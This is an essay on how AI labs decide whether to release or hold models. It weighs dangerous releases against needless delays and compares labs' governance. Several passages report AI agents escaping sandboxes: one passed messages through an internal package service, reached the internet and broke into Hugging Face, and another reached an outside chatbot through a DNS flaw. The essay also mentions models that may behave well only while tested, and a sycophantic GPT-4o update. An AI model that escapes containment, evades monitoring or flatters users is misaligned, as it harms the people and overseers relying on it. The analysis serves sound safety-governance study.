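# Deployment approval bodies at AI labs that answer for both dangerous releases and needless delay

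## What are the two ways an approval body can be wrong?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test a new model before customers can use it. They then decide whether to release it, hold it, or release it under conditions. This is a go/no-go decision, and the people who recommend or make it form an approval body. The decision can be about release to the public or to the company's own staff, who often get a model first.

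An approval body can make a false approval, releasing a system that the company should have held, or a false refusal, holding back a system that was safe to release. Drug regulators and space agencies have struggled with both errors for decades. One proposal for AI companies is to make a named person answer for each kind of error.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether holding back a model averted a disaster or was needless, because in either case no disaster follows. Two holds in 2026 show the difficulty. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April Anthropic published a 244-page safety document on Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at cyberattack that the company gave it only to selected partners. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model named Astra over cybersecurity concerns, while promising to release it eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's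 Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Astra came out in early September.

Statisticians would call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but plain names are safer because writers on regulation disagree about which is which. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) use "Type II" for approving an unsafe drug. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the same agency, uses "Type I" for that error.

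### Advocate, decider, person held to account

Three roles in a go/no-go decision are easy to confuse. An advocate argues for an outcome, a decider chooses, and a person held to account answers afterwards for a particular kind of error. In a small company, one executive may argue for the launch, approve it and take the credit or blame.

The right to object is a poor substitute for any of these roles. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle, that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. But the board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* describes safety staff who often accepted critical risks without numbers or arguments to justify doing so. AI companies can also be vague about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 75% for its go/no-go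 protocol, under which "a leadership team" approves a model or asks for more work, but calls for more detail on who decides and when.

Under the two-owner proposal, a danger owner answers for false approvals (dangerous releases) and a delay owner answers for false refusals (needless delays). Each argues their case to a separate decider, who makes the final choice. The decider is separate because a danger owner with the final say could avoid blame by approving nothing, and a delay owner could avoid it by approving everything.

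### The threshold rule

The decider needs some way to weigh the two errors against each other. Let p be the probability that the release is dangerous, H the loss if a dangerous system ships, and D the loss if the company holds a safe one. Shipping carries an expected loss of p × H. Holding costs D only when the system was safe after all, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × D. Shipping is better when p × H is smaller than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

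p < D / (D + H)

Suppose that holding back a harmless model costs $10 million (D), releasing a dangerous one costs $990 million (H), and the model has a 3% chance of being dangerous (p). The threshold for holding is D / (D + H), or 1%, and the model's risk is three times that. The expected loss is $29.7 million from shipping and $9.7 million from holding, so the company should hold even though the model is 97% likely to be harmless.

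If the company held back a hundred such models, that last figure implies that about 97 of the holds would be false refusals, though each would still have been the better bet at the time. An approval can also be a sound decision and turn out badly. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* summarises work on the FDA by the political scientists Carpenter and Ting, who argue that a drug's later withdrawal does not by itself show that the regulator erred, since the approval process may have had no way to detect the harm. An owner should therefore answer for the decision rather than the outcome.

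The rule comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out when a doctor should treat a patient who may have a disease. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*, the doctor treats once the probability of disease passes 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating the sick and H is the harm of treating the healthy. The same formula applies to holding a model instead of treating a patient. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states the rule for AI releases in terms of odds. A lab should deploy when the odds of danger are no higher than one over the loss ratio, which is the loss from an unsafe release divided by the loss from a needless delay. In the worked case that ratio is 99.

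Only the ratio between the harms of the two errors matters, and it differs from case to case. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), a review of clinical trial design, contrasts a disease that always kills with high blood pressure, for which many drugs exist. Refusing a good drug does far more harm in the first case. An opinion article, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, cites an analysis of pancreatic cancer that put the best tolerance for approving an ineffective drug at 23.9% to 27.8%, against the customary 2.5%. By the same logic, delaying a model does the public little harm if rival products can already do most of what it does, however much its maker stands to earn.

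### What a test is worth

Now suppose the company has a third choice, which is to run a short test that costs 1 million, including the cost of delay. The test catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The company ships the model if the test doesn't flag it and holds it otherwise.

| Choice | Loss if dangerous (3%) | Loss if safe (97%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now | 990 | 0 | 29.7 |
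| Hold | 0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Test, then follow the result | 1 + 20% of 990 = 199 | 1 + 5% of 10 = 1.5 | 7.4 |

Testing is the better choice because the result can change the decision. A clean result lowers the probability of danger from 3% to about 0.65%, under the 1% threshold, while a flag raises it to about 33%. The delay is justified here, and a delay owner who understood the arithmetic would ask for it.

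With these numbers, the test is worth running only if p is between roughly 0.2% and 4.1%. Below that range the company should ship without testing, and above it the company should hold without testing. Pauker and Kassirer derived two such thresholds for diagnostic tests. If the test caught fewer than about 72% of dangerous systems, holding without testing would be better than running it.

So both the 80% and the 5% need evidence. Kaur illustrates this with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If testers succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, they learn a good deal from a single failed attempt. If they succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, they learn less from five failures in a row. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that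 laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

### More choices than yes and no

A company can also change the deployment it is considering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes deployment protocols as determining whether, how and under what conditions a system is deployed. Each set of conditions has its own H and D. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks as of June 2026, and puts public access to the most advanced models above an acceptable level and internal use below it. Access for vetted customers might be acceptable if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked.

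In a staged release, a small group gets the model first, or everyone gets it with limited functions, and the company widens access as evidence comes in. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give an example that shows why this can be better than waiting. A patient must choose between two treatments in each of two periods. One works half the time, and the other has an unknown success rate that averages one half. Starting with the unknown treatment, and switching if it fails, yields about 1.08 healthy periods on average, compared with 1 for the familiar treatment. The gain comes from what the patient learns in the first period, and it depends on being able to switch back.

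Who gets a model first can matter as much as when it is released. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between attackers looking for software flaws and defenders patching them. Giving both sides a better model at once leads to more attacks and hardly helps the defenders, who have more steps to complete. Giving it to defenders first cuts the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.26 in the paper's calibration. For Mythos Preview, the researchers arrive at a head start of about 168 days. That number deserves little trust, because the capability estimates came from a panel of language models playing security experts, and the researchers chose a value for the harm from delay instead of measuring it. The mechanism is more persuasive, and there is a real example of it at Mozilla, which used early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

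Restricting access has drawbacks too. About fifty companies got Mythos early, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us Beyond* (2026) argues that they cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. If Anthropic overlooks the software that runs a hospital, people who had no say in the decision will suffer the consequences.

A hold also does not always make a dangerous model harmless, although the simple rule assumes it does. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that a company may still be using a model internally to help build a more capable successor, even if the public cannot use it. If so, a hold that covers only the public removes only part of H. Ziosi and colleagues add that outsiders know far less about how companies make internal release decisions than about how they make public ones.

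### Who sees each error

People notice the approval of a harmful drug much more than the refusal of a good one. The victims of a harmful drug have names, doctors and lawyers, while the patients whom a refused drug would have saved do not know that the refusal harmed them. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a critique of the agency, adds that a mistaken approval tends to correct itself, because a harmful drug on the market produces evidence of its harm, but a mistaken refusal does not, because a drug that nobody can take produces no evidence.

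Officials respond to what others can blame them for. The columnist Walter Williams, a critic of the FDA, quotes its commissioner Alexander Schmidt as saying in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser capture this pull with a weight, w, on deaths a treatment causes relative to deaths it fails to prevent. At w = 1.5, a patient would only just accept a drug with a 15% chance of saving them and a 10% chance of killing them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set w at 1. When Zeckhauser's wife Sally had advanced breast cancer, her doctors were reluctant to offer a bone marrow transplant because it killed 4% of patients. When asked, they guessed that it would improve the odds of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered.

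In the worked case, doubling the weight on harm from a release would lower the threshold from 1% to about 0.5%, and the company would hold back the model even after a clean test.

Inside a company, the pressure may instead favor release. A month's delay shows up in the accounts as lost revenue, but a 1% chance of disaster doesn't show up at all, and 99 times in 100 the launch goes well and seems to vindicate whoever pushed for it. NASA's managers learned from a similar record before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Rubber seals in its boosters had eroded on earlier flights, including a cold-weather launch a year before, but had held. Astronomy magazine quotes Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision, as finding that the managers "thought it was safe to fly" and did not knowingly argue for a risky launch.

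AI companies feel a similar pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists market pressure among the things that will determine how long their safety efforts last. It also reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than delaying for a fixed period. But a visible incident can quickly shift the pressure toward delay. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pause came after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

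Approval bodies can lean towards caution or towards speed. The political scientist Heimann, in *Acceptable Risks* (1997), compares NASA with the FDA as agencies expected both to avoid holding up important advances and to prevent major accidents. Which demand weighs more depends on who is watching and what they can see. Making someone responsible for each kind of error is an attempt to make both visible to whoever decides.

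### Where the rule gives out

The calculation depends on p and H, and both are hard to estimate for the worst harms. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and treats an unsafe release as a hundred times worse than a delay. If an unsafe model would misbehave once in a hundred prompts, 915 clean, independent results are enough to justify release. If it would misbehave once in ten thousand, the regulator needs 92,097. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has only 520, and a model that misbehaves at the rarer rate would pass all of them about 95% of the time. A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model recognises the test and behaves well for its duration.

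Uncertainty about H can be enough to change the release decision. In the worked case, if H is $100 million, the threshold is about 9% and the company should ship. If H is $9.9 billion, the threshold is 0.1% and the company should hold the model back even after it passes the test. A danger owner and a delay owner could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the release, only because they have different estimates of H.

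Expected loss is a sensible guide for someone who will make many similar decisions and can recover from the bad ones. But later launches cannot make up for an irreversible harm, such as one that ends the company or kills a great many people. A board may reasonably set a ceiling on p for such harms, whatever the value of D. The ceiling need not be zero. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that some small enough chance of a fatal heart attack would be worth accepting even for a drug that only clears up acne.

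The two errors have equal standing when each has a named owner who can bring evidence and get a hearing. They can therefore still carry different weights, which come from H and D and are 99 to 1 in the worked case. If the decider wants extra caution because H is uncertain, that caution belongs openly in H, where the delay owner can contest it. If the decider instead shades every input a little towards the worst case, the adjustments compound. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe US environmental risk assessments in which analysts used a cautious 95th-percentile value for one factor after another and got a combined estimate beyond the 99th percentile of the actual risk.

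## Who decides at AI labs today, and who answers for each error?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate decides whether to release a risky model, with advice from a committee that the company's leadership picks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer decide together. Google DeepMind relies on councils, and Microsoft and Meta rely on groups of executives. All five have published rules meant to prevent wrongly approving a release, but none has publicly named a person who answers for wrongly refusing one.

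These rules are in safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies describe how they test for dangerous abilities and what they do if they find any. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union now call for something similar.

### OpenAI's process on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or accelerate AI research. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each area has two levels of ability: models at the "High" level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level need them while still in development.

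A release goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached one of the two levels, or asks for deeper tests, such as trials with human experts.
3. If the model has reached a level, staff write a second report. It covers how the harm could come about, how well each safeguard works, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
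4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the residual risk.

A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

OpenAI's advisory group has little power of its own. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may reappoint them, so a member who keeps arguing against launches could lose the seat within a year. Leadership also chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can make decisions without waiting for the group's opinion, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

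The ban on filibusters guards against one kind of needless delay, since an undecided committee can't hold a model back forever. But it does so by letting leadership bypass the people who warn of danger, and nobody has to show what is lost by waiting.

The framework addresses the loss from delay elsewhere, in weaker forms. The advisory group should try to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This helps the group choose between adequate remedies, but the loss from delay doesn't affect which remedies count as adequate. The threshold therefore doesn't include D, the loss from holding a safe model.

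OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with similar dangerous abilities and weaker protection. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that a release adds less harm when the world already faces much the same danger, so H, the loss from a dangerous release, is smaller.

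OpenAI's procedures also address dangerous releases more than needless delay. OpenAI can ask the advisory group for an urgent review if a risk of severe harm develops quickly, but it has no equivalent process for a model that has waited too long. It promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but not for holding models back. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, but a needless delay does not count as one.

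### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28 to show how it meets the new laws, and said that the older one remained the foundation. The new framework sets a much lower bar for serious risk than the older one, at a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. Otherwise, it writes down why the risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

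That written justification helps anyone who later has to judge a release, but a hold leaves no equivalent record. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It then applies safety margins when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each precaution may be sensible alone, but no one has the job of assessing how much delay they cause together.

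The new framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC legally responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited legally responsible in the EU, under the oversight of the Irish company's directors. The framework refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of who approves a release.

The list of people who may propose changes to the framework is more specific: the advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and "executive leadership". (The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).) Nobody on the list represents users who are waiting for a model, unless the executives do.

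In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the document dates from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it described. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, designates Astra the company's first Critical model, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

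OpenAI published further rules piecemeal. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI described its aspiration as making these documents full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice. It does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December, so the April 2025 appendix remains the fullest public account of who decides.

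On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The advisory group may check the decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

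The second stage is a bigger step than "internal" suggests, because a model that staff use for real work can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier internal release, in which some staff used a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The main argument for staged release is that a small release can reveal problems that testing misses.

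### Anthropic's two deciders

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The officer's job is to see that the company follows the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

The two of them must make a risk-benefit determination. This gives losses from delay a more formal place than they have at OpenAI, because the company loses the benefit of releasing a safe model when it holds the model back. In a written comparison, a reader can at least look for D and ask where the estimate came from. But the same two people weigh both sides, and neither is specifically assigned to find out what would be lost by a hold.

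The Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest role at these companies to a danger owner. Unlike the danger owner in the two-owner proposal, the officer helps make the decision instead of arguing before a separate decider. If both the officer and the chief executive must sign, the officer in effect has a veto, and the chief executive's interest in launching is the only counterweight.

If Anthropic's case for a release rests largely on risks that other developers already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust is an independent body that Anthropic set up to help choose its directors.

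The argument that triggers this rule is often correct. Suppose rivals' models already create a 2% yearly chance of some disaster, and one more release would raise it to 2.2%. The release's benefits may justify the extra 0.2 points. But a rival can make the same argument next month, starting from 2.2%, and Anthropic can make it again after that. After ten such releases the chance is 4%, even though nobody has approved an increase of more than 0.2 points.

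OpenAI deals with this problem by setting conditions, such as the public announcement and the promise to stay safer than the rival. Outsiders can check whether an announcement appeared. OpenAI's framework does not require extra board approval in this case. Anthropic instead brings in approvers who are further from the launch and can choose to consider the whole series of releases. A company could use both safeguards.

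### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case when a model reaches a capability level the company considers critical. Google can make the model generally available only after a governance body has judged the case adequate. The February 2025 version lists three possible bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A September 2025 revision extended the reviews to some large internal deployments. An outsider can't tell from the framework which council would decide about a given model, or which members would have to explain a mistake.

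Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025, is clearer about who makes the final decision. Staff send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who then decide. In it, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's added benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely.

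The benefits test is a step towards treating the errors together, but it applies only to staff who want to release a model. They must show that its benefits are worth the risk, while staff who want to hold it don't have to show that the reduction in risk is worth the lost benefits. If nobody writes a recommendation, nobody makes either comparison.

Under the framework Meta published the same month, research or product teams review the residual risk, with help from reviewers in other disciplines where necessary. "A leadership team" then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model. Meta does not say who is on the team or how its members would settle a disagreement.

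### The European duty to assign responsibility

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, goes further than any of these frameworks in requiring companies to decide who is responsible. It is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta declined. The safety chapter deals with "systemic" risks, roughly those of very large-scale harm, and asks signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility:

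- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities.
- **Assurance** belongs to internal or external auditors, who check that the rest is working.

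The Code's risk owner, who answers for a product's dangers, is the person who wants the product to succeed. This is almost the reverse of the danger owner in the two-owner proposal. The Code's choice makes sense because that person controls the staff and the schedule and can fix problems early. If the head of product could leave danger to someone else, the safety team would be the last to learn of problems.

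The drawback is that the head of product also answers for revenue. The Code relies on the monitoring executive to correct for that.

The Code addresses systemic risk, which doesn't include late products, so it makes no one responsible for needless delay. A company could follow it perfectly and still have nobody who notices that a safe model has gone unreleased for three months.

OpenAI calls its governance framework a public summary of the safety and security framework that the Code requires. The full version may therefore name executives where the summary names only companies.

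### Who is named for each error

The responsibilities below come from the companies' published rules. These date from different years, and some companies may have changed their internal practice since publishing them.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse or block it | Named for a false approval | Named for a false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Board can reverse | Chief executive or designate, who accepts the residual risk | Nobody |
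| Anthropic | Staff who assess the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some cases | Both deciders | Nobody, though benefits count in the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A governance council | Not stated | A council, not a person | Nobody |
| Microsoft | Staff who write the recommendation | Executive officers or delegates | Board oversees | Executive officers as a group | Nobody, though benefits count in the decision |
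| Meta | Research or product teams, with reviewers | "A leadership team" | Not stated | Nobody by name or title | Nobody |

At these companies, a named person answers for dangerous releases, but that person is usually the one who decides whether to release. No one is named to answer for needless delay, though commercial leaders informally push against it. At OpenAI, the chief executive accepts the residual risk but also answers to investors for the company's growth. No official below the chief executive answers only for dangerous releases. The advisory group comes closest, but leadership can reject its advice.

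Labs have far more formal procedures for dangerous releases than for needless delay. To handle danger, OpenAI has reports, thresholds, a committee and a route to the board. These make a risk harder to forget, which is valuable even if nobody is responsible for it. They also make it possible to reconstruct later what the deciders knew.

Someone may need to answer for delay even if the chief executive already dislikes it. A chief executive's impatience reflects what the company loses, which can be very different from what the public loses. When a model would help hospitals or defenders against cyberattacks, the public may lose more from a delay than the company does. A commercial executive might still object to the two-owner proposal, saying that delay needs no owner because the most powerful person in the company already dislikes it. That objection is serious, and on most days it is probably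 right.

Informal pressure to launch also comes without an estimate of how much harm a delay does. If the chief executive only asks why a launch is late, nobody can check a year later whether the urgency was justified. Someone formally responsible for needless delay would have to give a figure and defend it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked with the model said its behaviour felt slightly off.

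OpenAI released the update on April 25. It turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. On May 2, the company wrote that releasing it had been the wrong call.

The testers had not identified the problem exactly. According to the same account, they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and OpenAI's checks before deployment did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The user tests may have been misleading, since people tend to like flattery, at least for a while. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check.

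The case for release rested on users' approval, a rough numerical measure of what they would lose from a delay. There was no comparable measure of the harm, only the testers' intuition. A danger owner could have pointed out this imbalance and asked for a few more days to find out what was bothering the testers. A delay owner would have had trouble objecting, because the existing version of GPT-4o was working and users would have lost little from a short wait.

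OpenAI's main safety procedures didn't cover this kind of case. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had limited its Preparedness Framework to new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching one of its thresholds for severe harm. It had also decided to handle persuasion outside the framework because, it said, the risk didn't fit the criteria. A model that flatters hundreds of millions of people can do real damage without coming near a weapons threshold. Even a company with a detailed process for catastrophic risks may have no one responsible for moderate ones.

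Afterwards OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to build evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to an early test phase, and announce even subtle updates.

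These changes are sensible, and the first matters most because a tester's hunch can now stop a launch. But hunches are sometimes wrong, and if testers learn that vague unease is enough to block a release and that nobody checks their objections afterward, they will have little reason to object carefully. OpenAI could record the objections and check how often later evidence supports them. It did not say who would do this, or who would make the final decision the next time the numbers conflicted with the testers' judgment.

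One bad update also can't show that testers' judgment is generally more reliable than metrics, because the public hears about testers' misgivings only when the launch goes badly.

### The pauses of 2026

The GPT-4o decision was about a product OpenAI could withdraw within days. In 2026 the company had to decide whether to stop work on models that the public didn't yet have.

In July an OpenAI research model that the company had no plans to release got around the controls on an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model used an internal service for storing software packages to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate, and reached the internet through the same service. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. A review that covered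 only public releases would have had no opportunity to prevent the break-in.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company then immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each kind of work separately to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

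OpenAI slowed its training because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which the company treated as a real possibility from August 7. It wanted to strengthen its research environments and monitoring before continuing, and to test its safeguards on smaller training runs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

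OpenAI's statement uses "we" throughout and does not name who made the decision. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. Under the 2025 framework, Altman or a designate would have made the final decision. But the appendix containing that rule is mainly about deployments, so it's hard to be sure that the rule also applied to stopping a training run.

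OpenAI was more specific about what staff must do when an alarm goes off. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. That is reasonable for a single run, since losing a few hours of training does less harm than another break-in. Applying the same burden to a company-wide pause that lasts for weeks would hold up much more work.

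OpenAI also gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved projects into the more secure environments. This reduced the harm from the pause where it would have been greatest, since the company needed that research, among other things, to resume. Someone responsible for preventing needless delay would probably have asked for the same priority.

Anthropic suggested that a company with better safeguards could avoid such pauses, and Axios reports that it argued its own guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require one. If so, OpenAI's delay resulted from earlier weaknesses, and someone responsible for preventing needless delay should have been pressing for better containment months before. However, Axios also reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's confidence in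 August is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was being too careful.

The second pause came a month later. On September 20, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent training on a search task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the DNS settings. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the run took two and a half hours. If the alarm was in the most serious category, that was much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced in August.

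OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, investigated the cause and added two independent layers of protection. It has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds do not include the time people spend deciding whether to give the order.

The public record is unclear even about when OpenAI decided to pause training. An Associated Press story on KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, puts the decision a few hours after a disclosure on September 25 about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI's account in November says the pause began on September 20. Perhaps the company stopped some work on the first date and more on the second, or perhaps it announced late what it had already done. An outside judge would need to know,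 because a pause prompted by a technical fault should be assessed differently from one prompted by bad publicity.

OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. This condition protects against restarting too early, but it leaves open how much confidence is enough and who has to have it, and it sets no date for a review. The pause lasted 11 days, though it could have lasted two days or two months under the same condition.

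During the pause, OpenAI also delayed a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would act without authorisation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the delay as the company's choice, and neither article identifies the person who made it.

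Here a named official at least explained a refusal in public and gave a reason that someone could later check. Jain did mention persistence as a capability worth having. But the person explaining the hold was the head of safety systems, and nobody with an equivalent title explained what users would lose by waiting or when the wait would become too long.

In August and September, a company competing with other labs twice stopped some of its most valuable work and then delayed a flagship model. These three decisions are evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine what a company does. But the company made them after visible incidents and under pressure from lawmakers, so they may not show much about what it would do in a year without either.

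They also show how little a company reveals about what it loses by being cautious, even when it has good reason to publicize those losses. In August OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the company later described its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and that shared rules would reduce the problem.

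A delay costing $10 million and one costing $50 million could both fairly be called a "great" cost, but they can lead to opposite decisions. In the earlier worked case, a dangerous release costs $990 million and the model has a 3% chance of being dangerous. If the delay costs $10 million, the threshold is 1% and the company should wait, but if it costs $50 million, the threshold is nearly 5% and the company should go ahead.

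## When do two opposed advocates find more than one neutral reviewer?

A lab that wants figures for both the danger of a release and the harm from delaying it could ask one neutral team to find them. Economists have studied when this works, mostly in courts and government ministries. They found that a neutral investigator has little reason to complete the search if the employer can reward only the final decision and not the evidence behind it. In that case, two opposed advocates find more, provided that the decision-maker can check their evidence and neither side controls it. AI labs can check much of the evidence about danger, but they are further from giving both sides equal access to it.

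### Why one searcher stops halfway

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, made the standard argument for splitting the work. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, had already given a simple version with three possible decisions. For a lab, these could be a wide release, a hold, and a limited release to selected customers, which is the default. The model works as follows:

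- One piece of evidence may turn up in favour of a wide release, and another in favour of a hold.
- Looking for either piece costs the searcher some effort, K, and succeeds with probability x.
- If the decider sees only one piece, the decision follows it. If the decider sees both pieces or neither, the limited release continues.
- The searcher's reward depends only on the decision.

Tirole defends the last assumption by pointing out that useful information is hard to describe in a contract before anyone has found it. Lawyers often earn more for winning, whatever the quality of their arguments, and people judge ministers by what they obtain for their ministries.

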